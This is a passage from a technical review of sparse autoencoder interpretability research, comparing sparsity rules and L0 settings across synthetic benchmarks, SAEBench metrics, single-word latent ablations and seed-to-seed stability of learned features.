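The earlier threshold calculation suggests why. With perpendicular columns, an L0 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ gives a threshold of $\sqrt{\lambda}$. In these data, an absent feature has a projection of 0, while nearly every present feature has a strength above 0.6. Any threshold between 0 and 0.6 selects exactly the right features, so L0 stays at 11 for every $\lambda$ up to about 0.36. The experiment used a tanh penalty instead of an exact count, which would change the numbers but not the reasoning.

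A language model probably has no such gap, because weak features and interference produce many values between absent and clearly present. A different coefficient did move JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma well past an L0 of 300. The plateau may also depend on the training method. These autoencoders follow a 2025 recipe from Anthropic, in which the gradient through the threshold also reaches the encoder. In the original JumpReLU design, the sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds.

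JumpReLU had an advantage over BatchTopK on Gemma at high L0. On layer 12, the decoder measure was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Above those values, the measure rose much less for JumpReLU, which also did much better at sparse probing. At low L0, the two performed similarly.

Separate thresholds may account for this. The researchers projected inputs onto the decoder columns of BatchTopK autoencoders and plotted how often each value occurred. A dictionary with little mixing should give a narrow peak around zero, because most latents are irrelevant to most inputs. The peak was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. It was narrowest at 750, but that plot also had a large hump of strong projections.

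Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret the plot for 750 as a sign that L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. BatchTopK applies one cutoff to all latents, while JumpReLU can raise one latent's threshold without changing the others. The thresholds of the JumpReLU autoencoders became more varied as L0 rose, which supports this explanation.

### Whether L1 also settles near the right count

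Plain L1 does not seem to have had the same test. *SynthSAEBench* includes L1 autoencoders with an L0 between 15 and 45, but it did not let L0 settle by itself. After $\lambda$ increased gradually over the first third of training, a controller adjusted it to reach each target L0, raising it by up to 0.03% per step when too many latents were active and lowering it when too few were. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same recommended settings for its L1 autoencoders at seven values of L0.

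Older experiments varied $\lambda$ directly. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* used an L1 autoencoder to look for known features in toy data. In early 2023, *Minor sparse coding update* by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge trained many such autoencoders with different widths and values of $\lambda$, and scored each by how closely its dictionary matched the true features. This score shows which values of $\lambda$ recover the features, but not whether L0 stays near the true value as $\lambda$ changes.

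The algebra gives some reason to expect a plateau for L1 as well. Soft thresholding removes projections below $\lambda/2$, so with the correct dictionary on the fifty-feature data, L0 would stay at 11 for any $\lambda$ up to about 1.2. The activations would shrink by as much as 0.6, but the right latents would still be active.

However, the dictionary might not stay correct. An L1 penalty rewards merging features that occur together, but in the one-latent hedging experiment, a stronger penalty stopped a latent from mixing in a positively correlated feature. I can't tell which effect would dominate with 50 correlated features.

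Some theory supports L1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2020 proof by Wang, Wu and Yu that the true dictionary is the unique sharp local minimum of L1 minimisation. That proof applies only to complete dictionaries, which have as many directions as dimensions, so it does not cover superposition.

*SynthSAEBench* also found, unexpectedly, that L1 autoencoders with an L0 of 25 matched the true feature directions better than any of the other four designs when the strength of each feature varied a lot between inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why.

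### Whether a language model has one correct L0

The post about the fifty-feature experiment makes the strongest version of the argument, that the only valid L0 is the true L0 of the data. Synthetic data has a true L0 by construction. A language model has one only if its activations are sums of separate features, each clearly present or absent. If some concepts are multidimensional or come in continuous degrees, the number of features present depends on how one counts them. Dictionary width adds to the difficulty, because a wider dictionary needs a higher L0 even for the same model.

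The decoder measure has a related weakness, since it relies on the assumption that a good dictionary has columns as close to perpendicular as possible. A model may represent related concepts, such as different fruits, with similar directions. A faithful dictionary would then have a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$ than one whose columns did not reflect the similarity.

Even when k equals the true L0, it can be the wrong number of latents for most inputs. If the five features from the first experiment were independent, the true L0 would still be 2, but about 32% of inputs would contain three or more features. Ordinary top-k with $k = 2$ would have to omit at least one feature on each of those inputs, so the condition of Theorem F.2 would hold. BatchTopK can avoid the problem by using fewer latents on simpler inputs.

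For this reason, I doubt that the BatchTopK results carry over to ordinary top-k as directly as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect. But BatchTopK doesn't always do better than ordinary top-k. It recovered far fewer features on one version of the data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Other ways to choose the count

Several methods let the number of active latents vary with the input:

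- *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a fixed k as a key drawback of top-k. Its Mutual Choice design is closely analogous to BatchTopK and can use more latents on difficult tokens.
- *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate how complex a text is and converts the estimate into a value of k for that input.
- *SoftSAE* (2026) learns the count for each input by gradient descent. It needs more compute, and researchers have to manage the change from a soft selection of latents to a hard one with care.

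*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) gives a geometric reason to let the number of active latents vary between inputs. If inputs lie on structures of different dimensions, the number of active latents should follow the dimension of each structure. This addresses how to divide active latents among inputs, but a method can divide them well and still use too many or too few overall. BatchTopK, for example, needs someone to choose the average number per input.

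One way to choose the number of active latents (L0) is to compare description lengths. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed in 2024 that researchers prefer the autoencoder whose activations take the fewest bits to write down. Identifying one active latent among 32,768 takes 15 bits, and recording its value takes additional bits, so the description gets longer with more active latents or a wider autoencoder. The comparison is fair only between autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error. Changing L0 at a fixed width also changes that error, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the method cannot select L0 when the width is fixed.

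They also tried to minimise the decoder cosine measure automatically during training. The procedure starts with a high L0, changes it slightly, and checks every 100 steps whether the measure has risen or fallen. A small bias towards lower values moves L0 across the flat region above the optimum. The procedure worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning in language models. The measure responds slowly to a change in L0, so it is easy to overshoot, and an autoencoder whose L0 drops too low may not recover.

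In 2025, Lee and colleagues introduced Approximate Feature Activation (AFA), which instead uses the length of the activation vector. If features are perpendicular, the squared length of an activation is the sum of the squared feature strengths, so AFA adds latents until their combined length is close to that of the input. *ClasSAE* (2026) compared a version called Top-AFA with other designs given a target L0 of about 380. Top-AFA settled at an average L0 of about 1,184, three times as many active latents as top-k, and explained 99.1% of the variance, compared with 97.0% for top-k.

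## Benchmarks of how specialised the latents are

The synthetic experiments showed that a sparsity rule and its setting can change the dictionary without raising the reconstruction error. To check for such changes in language models, researchers test whether a latent predicts a labelled concept or fits a short description, or they remove it and see what changes in the model.

### Labelled concepts and token patterns in GPT-2

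Gao and colleagues put together 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a product review is positive or whether a person is a journalist. For each task, they fitted a one-variable logistic regression to every latent and recorded the lowest loss that any latent reached:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log \sigma(w a_i + b) + (1-y) \log(1 - \sigma(w a_i + b))\,\big].$$

Here $y$ is the label, 1 or 0, and $a_i$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$. The function $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted to the task.

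On GPT-2 small, top-k autoencoders generally had lower probe loss than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty at the same L0. Both did much better than individual residual stream coordinates.

Shrinkage is unlikely to cause this difference, because the probe uses the value before the ReLU or the top-k selection, and $w$ and $b$ absorb any change of scale or bias. Two latents can then differ mainly in the direction of their encoder rows. The result is some evidence that the two rules lead to different encoder directions, and that the top-k directions match the labelled concepts better.

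But only concepts on the list count towards the score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural, and that it is quite noisy even with 61 tasks.

The second test needs no labels. It measures whether a simple description predicts when a latent is active, and it penalises descriptions that are too broad. For example, one latent in earlier work was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "active on *stop*" covers all of those cases, so its recall is perfect, but it also predicts activations on many texts where the latent is inactive. It would still get a high score from an automated method that depends mostly on recall.

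To measure precision as well, Gao and colleagues used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a method that takes little compute and describes a latent with short token patterns. It starts from a text on which the latent is active and finds the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half strength or more. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with padding, and any position where this makes no difference becomes a wildcard. They built each description from up to 16 activations and measured recall on another 16.

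At the same width and a similar L0, top-k autoencoders had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU autoencoders. Their precision was slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU value, but their F1 was higher. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that top-k latents have fewer spurious activations.

Unlike the probes, this test uses the activations after selection, so a latent can improve even if its encoder row doesn't change. When top-k drops false activations caused by interference, a token pattern fits the latent better. Top-k may also discard activations that the pattern correctly predicts, when a feature is only weakly present. This would explain the small loss of precision.

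Top-k did not remove all the weak, confusing activations. Among the densest latents in various GPT-2 autoencoders, the researchers repeatedly found one for the first token of a text. It was active on about 30% of tokens, with a value of about 14.7 on first tokens and much lower values on the others. The low values seemed uninterpretable, and the researchers suspect interference. Some dense latents also had a partner with a nearly opposite decoder column, which may exist only to cancel the false activations.

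### Raising k improves some scores and worsens others

In a third test, Gao and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and recorded how the model's scores for all $V$ tokens in its vocabulary changed at $T = 16$ positions. They subtracted the median change at each position, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predictions unaffected. If $\delta$ is the list of all $VT$ changes, the share of scores that the latent effectively influences is

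$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_1}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}\right)^2 .$$

The test assumes that a latent for one concept should affect a limited set of predictions, though a concept such as "this text is in French" would reasonably affect most of the vocabulary. The squared ratio gives an effective count of affected predictions, using the same formula as the ratio penalty for top-k. The share of predictions affected was 10–14% for latents in GPT-2 small and 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream.

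Effects became sparser as k increased, possibly because a low k forces latents to mix features, as in the synthetic experiments, and a mixed latent affects the predictions of several features at once. Each latent also contributes less when more of them are active, but this alone doesn't explain the trend, since halving every entry of $\delta$ leaves the ratio unchanged.

Descriptions of latents as token patterns showed the opposite trend, fitting best at a low k. A researcher who chose k by description quality would therefore pick a smaller value than one who chose it by ablation effects. As k increased, the probe score improved and then worsened.

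At $k = 512$, close to the number of dimensions in GPT-2 small, ablation effects became less sparse again. An autoencoder with 2,048 latents and the same $k$ still scored well on token patterns because many of its latents were very dense. A latent that is nearly always active is trivial to describe.

Gao and colleagues partly avoid this problem by predicting each latent's activation from its token patterns, decoding the predictions, and inserting the resulting reconstruction into GPT-2. Describing a latent only as "nearly always on" gives a poor reconstruction, because the size of the activation matters too. Wider autoencoders with a lower k did best, and their descriptions captured more of the model's behaviour than statistics of adjacent token pairs do. But token patterns can only express simple features, so the measure favours autoencoders that find simple features.

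### Ratings by people and by language models

Human ratings differ less clearly between the designs. In a double-blind study in the Gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found latents from Gated and L1 autoencoders comparably interpretable. They also found similar interpretability in a later study of JumpReLU, Gated and top-k autoencoders. So removing shrinkage clearly improved reconstruction, but did not clearly make the latents shown to raters more interpretable.

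Automated ratings, in which a language model replaces the human judge, have had a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues note that these ratings often show no statistically significant differences between designs. They also cite an August 2024 Anthropic comparison in which most newer designs performed about equally well, and better than the standard L1 autoencoder.

An average over randomly chosen latents can miss a problem that affects only a few of them. For example, in June 2024 Anthropic found uninterpretable dense latents in a top-k autoencoder with $k = 100$. Fifty latents, each active on a fifth of tokens, would make up 10 of the 100 active latents on an average token, but a random sample of a few hundred latents from a large dictionary might include none of them.

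SAEBench uses a common form of the automated test. GPT-4o mini writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it. A language model then receives the description and 14 new texts, 10 random and 4 that activate the latent, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. Random texts rarely activate a sparse latent, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 71%, which leaves little room for scores to differ between designs.

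Karvonen and colleagues also tested how much the scores depend on the network's training. They trained top-k autoencoders on a layer of Pythia-1B and on the same network with its random initial weights. The autoencoders for the trained network scored much better on probing, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. A random network has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the input tokens, so a latent can respond to a single word and be easy to describe. Latents can therefore score high on automated interpretability without representing concepts the model uses.

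### SAEBench's tests of concepts

Most of the other metrics in SAEBench start from concepts that people have labelled. The autoencoders cover seven designs and three widths, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, with L0 between 20 and 1,000. All of them were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The table compares L1 with the other designs on Gemma 2 2B at the largest width.

| Metric | What the researchers do | Result for L1 |
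|---|---|---|
| One-latent probing | Predict a label from the single latent whose average activation differs most between the two classes | Best overall at an L0 above 200 |
| Absorption | Measure how much of a first-letter direction comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter | Worse than all other designs |
| Spurious correlation removal | Remove gender latents from a classifier that confuses gender with profession | Worse than all other designs |
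| Targeted probe perturbation | Remove the latents for one class and compare the damage to its classifier with the damage to others | Worse than all other designs |
| RAVEL | Swap latents between two cities to change the predicted country but not the language | Worse than all other designs |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents for dangerous biology and test whether the model keeps its other knowledge | Comparable |

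L1 also came last on loss recovered, so the other designs beat it on five of the eight metrics. Matryoshka autoencoders led on five metrics, all those in the table except unlearning. Their advantage was clearest at an L0 between 40 and 200, even though they reconstructed less well than BatchTopK.

The Matryoshka autoencoders in this comparison also select latents with BatchTopK, so their lead over plain BatchTopK autoencoders comes from the nested loss. They led other designs by 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. Nesting the loss seems to matter more for keeping general concepts in their own latents than the choice among the newer sparsity rules.

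Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biographies of male professors and female nurses only. The classifier can use either gender or profession to tell them apart. The researchers then set the 20 latents most relevant to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses. The score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

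where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before the latents are removed, $A_{\text{abl}}$ the accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the score is 0.5.

A high score requires a small group of latents to contain nearly all the information about gender and little about profession. If they contained much about profession, removing them would damage the profession classification, which should be preserved.

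### Why L1 can be best at probing and worst at separation

An autoencoder can score well on one-latent probing if it has one good latent for a concept, even if hundreds of others also contain part of it. Removing the concept is harder, because the other latents still contain information about it. An L1 autoencoder with a high L0 could have an excellent detector for French text and still spread the French direction over many latents. This would reconcile the two results, but Karvonen and colleagues do not test it.

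L1's success at probing seems to conflict with the GPT-2 result, in which top-k produced better probes, but the tests differ. Gao and colleagues tried every latent and used pre-activations, whereas SAEBench selects one latent by its difference in average activation and then uses activations averaged over the text. L1 also led only at an L0 above the usual range. The probing scores in SAEBench all fall within a narrow range, so the ranking may depend on small differences.

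The absorption score may be slightly unfair to L1. Let $p$ be the direction of a first-letter probe, with length 1. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the letter's main latents along $p$, and $A$ the total of all positive contributions from other latents. When the main latents contribute less than the activation itself contains, so that $M < p^\top x$, the score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M},$$

and otherwise it is 0. Lower is better. This version works in all layers and counts the partial and shared absorption that the original measure missed.

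Suppose the activation contains 2.0 along $p$. If the main latent contributes all of it, the score is 0. If the L1 penalty shrinks that contribution to 1.7 and other latents add 0.1 through small overlaps with $p$, the score is $0.1/1.8$, or about 0.06, although no latent has absorbed anything.

However, shrinkage probably doesn't explain the whole result, because P-annealing consistently had less absorption than Gated, which was designed to avoid shrinkage. Gated also reconstructed better, so this is a clear case of a better sparsity-reconstruction curve going with worse latents.

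### Effects of L0 and width

A higher L0 reduced absorption and improved the scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation. Those two scores were still better at L0 values above 400, which surprised Karvonen and colleagues. They suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's fifty-feature experiment, in which setting L0 too low had that effect, supports this.

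Spurious correlation removal did not keep improving in the same way, and human interpretability often benefits from a lower L0. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across several tasks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated a higher range of 200 to 250 for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B because they were trying to avoid mixed decoder columns.

Widening the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores. Absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly with Matryoshka training. In a wider dictionary, individual latents can therefore be easier to describe, while the latents for general concepts miss more examples of those concepts.

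The effect of width on spurious correlation removal is unclear for L1. The main text of SAEBench describes Matryoshka as the only design that gets better at separating concepts with width, but a more detailed breakdown in the appendix shows L1 also improving from 16,000 to 65,000 latents, though it started with the lowest scores.

The ranking also depends on the language model. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka lost its advantage on spurious correlation removal, and the other metrics based on labelled concepts also changed substantially. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the small model representing professions, spelling and similar concepts less robustly. If they are right, a low score on Pythia-160M may reflect the model's weak grasp of a concept rather than a fault in the autoencoder.

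Their training recipe adds some uncertainty to the comparison of L1 with top-k, because using the same learning rate and number of tokens for all designs is fair in one sense but could favour a design that suits those settings. Small differences are also hard to trust because several of these scores vary a lot from one autoencoder to the next, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show in their own paper on synthetic data. They also show that averaging this out would take many training runs, which are often too expensive on language models. L1's poor results on four related tests are more convincing than any one ranking of the newer designs.

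### Scores against known features

Synthetic data reduces the noise and supplies a full list of concepts. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five autoencoders of each design at each L0 they tested between 15 and 45. For most designs, the variation between the five was too small to see in the plots.

They score the decoder by pairing latents with features so that each latent gets a different feature and the total similarity is as high as possible. With $v_j$ as the decoder column of latent $j$ and $w_i$ as the direction of feature $i$, the direction match is the average over all 4,096 latents:

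$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} \lvert v_j^\top w_i \rvert .$$

A perfect dictionary scores 1. A random one scores above 0, because with so many features, even a random column has a similarity of about 0.15 with one of them.

The F1 score measures how well a latent's activations match the presence of a feature. Each latent is treated as a detector for the feature that its decoder column most resembles. Even the Matryoshka autoencoders, which did best, peaked at an F1 of about 0.88.

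L1 did worse than BatchTopK and JumpReLU in a version of the data with deeper hierarchies, where features could be nested up to six levels. At an L0 of 25, it performed poorly on direction match, F1 and explained variance, while the other two were in the middle on both latent quality and reconstruction. Dead latents do not seem to be the reason. In the standard version of the benchmark, L1 had no trouble with them as long as the penalty increased gradually at first, whereas BatchTopK developed more of them at an L0 of 15.

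Direction match and F1 need to be separate scores because one can improve while the other falls. This happened in the setting where L1 had the best direction match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the standard deviation of every feature's strength from 0.5 to as much as 10, with average strengths of 4 to 5 before negative values were set to zero. For every design, the direction match improved because very strong activations make a direction easier to find, but F1 fell because weak activations became hard to tell from interference.

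At high variation, L1 learned better directions than BatchTopK, although its detection got worse, as did that of the other methods. This is an extreme setting, in which about a third of the strengths would be negative and are set to zero. Still, the result shows that removing the L1 penalty does not always give a better dictionary.

### Precision, recall and the gap to supervised probes

F1 depends heavily on L0. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision in *SynthSAEBench*, the same tradeoff researchers had seen in language models. Suppose a feature is present on 100 inputs, and its latent is active on 80 of them and on 10 inputs without the feature. Precision is 0.89, recall 0.80 and F1 0.84. If a higher L0 makes the latent active on 95 of the 100 and on 50 inputs without the feature, with no change in its direction, recall rises to 0.95, precision drops to 0.66 and F1 falls to 0.78.

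Comparing L1 and top-k autoencoders at different L0 would confuse the effect of L0 with any difference in their dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso largely avoided this by matching L0. But even at the same average L0, some latents can have better thresholds than others, so one method can still have more latents with high recall and the other more with high precision.

Supervised probes did much better than any autoencoder. Logistic regressions trained with the correct labels had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. Every feature in these data is a single direction by construction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the gap comes from the autoencoders and their training. In a language model, such a gap could also come from concepts that are not single directions.

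The gap makes the learned directions look worse than they are. The researchers chose a threshold for each probe to maximise its F1 on validation data, but they counted a latent as active whenever its value was above zero. A latent with a good encoder row and too low a threshold would lose F1 that a tuned threshold could recover. They could test this by tuning the latents' thresholds in the same way.

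Kantamneni and colleagues reported in 2025 that logistic regression outperforms sparse autoencoders at probing language models. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of their tasks. When the concept is known and labelled examples exist, a probe is usually the better detector. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, a use that tests based on labels cannot measure.

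### Removing latents for single words

A latent can be easy to describe but have little effect on the model's output. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues studied the simplest latents, those tied to one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangular". They subtracted a latent's contribution from the activation and measured how much the model's score for the word fell.

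In 178 of 208 tests, each on one layer of a model, removing the single-word latent lowered the word's score significantly more than removing other latents with similar activation sizes. The effect was larger in late layers, while removals in early layers disrupted the subsequent layers more.

The model can sometimes compensate for removed latents because other latents carry the same information. To measure this, Cho and colleagues converted the activation after each removal directly into token predictions. They counted a word as recovered if its rank was at most twice its original rank, or if it started in the top few and stayed there.

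| Autoencoders | Sparsity rule in training | Language model | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom's set, one layer | L1 | GPT-2 small | 27% |
| Gemma Scope | JumpReLU | Gemma 2 2B | 71% |
| Community set | BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B | 68% |
| Gemma Scope | JumpReLU | Gemma 3 1B | 91% |
| Community set | BatchTopK | Gemma 3 1B | 68% |
| Llama Scope | Top-k | Llama 3.1 8B | 98% |
| Llama Scope | Top-k | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 96% |

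The L1 and top-k autoencoders were trained on different language models, and the L1 result covers only one layer of a very small model. Llama Scope's autoencoders were also converted from top-k to JumpReLU after training. These results therefore don't show that L1 gives the most important latents and top-k the most redundant ones.

Comparisons within a single model are more informative. For 627 pairs of latents tied to the same words in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, removing the BatchTopK latents had larger effects than removing those from Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders. The autoencoders also differed in width and training, so Cho and colleagues then compared top-k and JumpReLU autoencoders of equal width, from one source, for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. This time, across 142 latents, removing the JumpReLU ones had larger effects.

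They conclude from the reversal that the activation function alone cannot explain the difference between families, and that the rest of the training recipe may be responsible. This is plausible because initialization and the treatment of dead latents have already turned out to matter a lot. But the evidence is weaker than a true reversal would be, because one comparison involves BatchTopK and the other ordinary top-k, which can behave very differently. The controlled test also covers only one layer, and the *p*-value for its average effect is 0.036.

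In one comparison of L1 and top-k on equal terms, Cho and colleagues counted single-word latents in the SAEBench autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Out of 16,384 latents, they found 162 with L1, 150 with top-k and 156 with BatchTopK. They take the similar counts as a sign that the activation function has little effect on how common such latents are.

The selection method makes similar counts of single-word latents almost inevitable. It compares each decoder column with the model's token embeddings and measures how far the best match exceeds the second best. It keeps only latents in the top 1% of their layer on this measure, then drops those whose best match is too weak. It can therefore return at most about 164 of 16,384 latents, whatever the sparsity rule. Nearly all of the top 1% passed the second check in these three autoencoders. The counts cannot show whether L1 or top-k learns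 more single-word latents, or whether the two rules learn latents for the same words.

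## Whether repeated training finds the same features

Benchmarks score one trained autoencoder at a time. Researchers can also train the same autoencoder several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and check whether the same latents appear. This test needs no labels or descriptions.

If a language model has a definite set of features and training finds them, every run should produce nearly the same dictionary. But if runs produce different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well, each is one of many workable decompositions, and a feature found in one may be there only because of the random seed.

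### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one training run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired latents across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They matched the encoder rows and the decoder columns separately. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so such a match rarely occurs by chance.

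Two top-k autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart in another run. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, so a single run misses features that a person would recognise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

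Every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similar latents in two of them are weaker evidence of a common feature than they seem.

### Stability and reconstruction under each rule

On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated autoencoders, both trained with an L1 penalty, shared more features across random seeds than top-k autoencoders did, even at equal sparsity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent separately. In their main experiment, they trained 96 top-k autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared one of them with the other $N = 95$. If $v_i$ is a decoder column in the first autoencoder and $v_j^{(r)}$ a column in run $r$, the reappearance rate of latent $i$ is

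$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(v_i, v_j^{(r)}\big) \geq 0.7\Big].$$

A latent's rate is the share of the other runs that contain a similar column. Latents with a rate of at least 95% count as stable, and those with a rate of at most 5% count as unstable. The table compares the sparsity rules at the same layer, with 16,384 latents for each rule.

| Rule | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
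|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

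With about 60 active latents, L1 has almost no unstable latents but explains six percentage points less variance than top-k. JumpReLU and HierarchicalTopK fall between the two on both measures.

Poor reconstruction doesn't fully account for L1's stability. L1 with 91 active latents explains about the same share of variance as top-k with 32 and is still clearly more stable, although it uses nearly three times as many active latents. Similarly, JumpReLU with 93 active latents matches the reconstruction of top-k with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

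Differences of a few points between rows may mean little. Elsewhere in the paper, 8.0% of latents are unstable and 44.7% are stable in top-k autoencoders of the same width at the same layer. But L1 remained the most stable rule when Gerasimov and colleagues varied the similarity threshold.

They also avoided the tradeoff by pooling the latents from several top-k runs, removing near-duplicates, and starting a new autoencoder from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary top-k autoencoder and had far fewer unstable latents. This method requires several full training runs, so it does not show that a single run can both explain that much variance and learn such stable latents.

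### Results that point the other way

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) found that top-k and BatchTopK were the most consistent of seven autoencoder designs across training runs. The study used autoencoders with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and measured consistency as the average similarity of decoder columns matched one-to-one between runs. Top-k scored about 0.80.

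Unlike the GPT-2 comparison, this one did not hold L0 equal across designs, because Song and colleagues chose the settings for each design that gave the highest agreement between runs. Their L1 autoencoder also had many rarely active latents, which agree poorly between runs under any sparsity rule. Among the top-k latents, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. An L1 training recipe that leaves fewer rare latents could therefore change L1's ranking.

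In Song and colleagues' test on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, top-k matched the true feature directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for L1. They drew the feature strengths from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. A ReLU latent cannot be negative, which may have lowered L1's score for a reason unrelated to the penalty.

Other training choices can matter more than the sparsity rule. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained top-k autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, and three seeds shared fewer than 2% of their live latents. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained top-k autoencoders with 8,192 latents on the same layer and found that 64% of latents were stable at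 $k = 64$.

Jedryszek and Crook used a stricter definition that includes the encoder, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. The average similarity of a decoder column to its closest counterpart was at most 0.32 in their runs and 0.79 in those of Lim and colleagues. That gap between two versions of top-k is larger than most reported gaps between top-k and L1.

An L1 penalty does not guarantee stability either. Jedryszek and Crook also trained L1 autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, with decoder columns of length 1 and the usual matched initialization of encoder and decoder. Only 1.7% of the latents met the strict definition of shared.

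### What the unstable latents represent

Unstable latents in the GPT-2 autoencoders were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Automated descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned spelling more often. "Substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions and 11% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones.

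Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones. This was true even though they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable latents' lower activity.

Two training runs can represent the same structure with different directions, so an unstable latent is not necessarily noise. Suppose a concept occupies a plane, as days of the week seem to, and one run covers it with three latents at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another run might place them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets can reconstruct any point in the plane, but each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match.

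Gerasimov and colleagues trained top-k autoencoders on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was much more consistent across runs than expected by chance.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run occupied roughly the same subspace as those of another. That subspace was large, with an effective dimension of roughly 500 out of 768 (about 65%), compared with 81% for stable latents. Two runs can share a subspace that large and still have few individual concepts in common. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as a possible mechanism and do not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

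In a control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, although the automated descriptions of the latents could still score highly. The stable latents of the trained model therefore depend on something it learned. The control used top-k, so it is unclear whether L1 would also produce unstable latents on a random network or whether the penalty creates some stability by itself.

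### More active latents

Stability falls as k increases, both in the GPT-2 results and in Lim and colleagues' results on Pythia-70M. The table gives their results after one billion training tokens, with 8,192 latents and three seeds. A latent is stable here if it has a counterpart in both other runs.

| k | Dead latents | Stable, all latents | Stable, live latents only |
|---|---|---|---|
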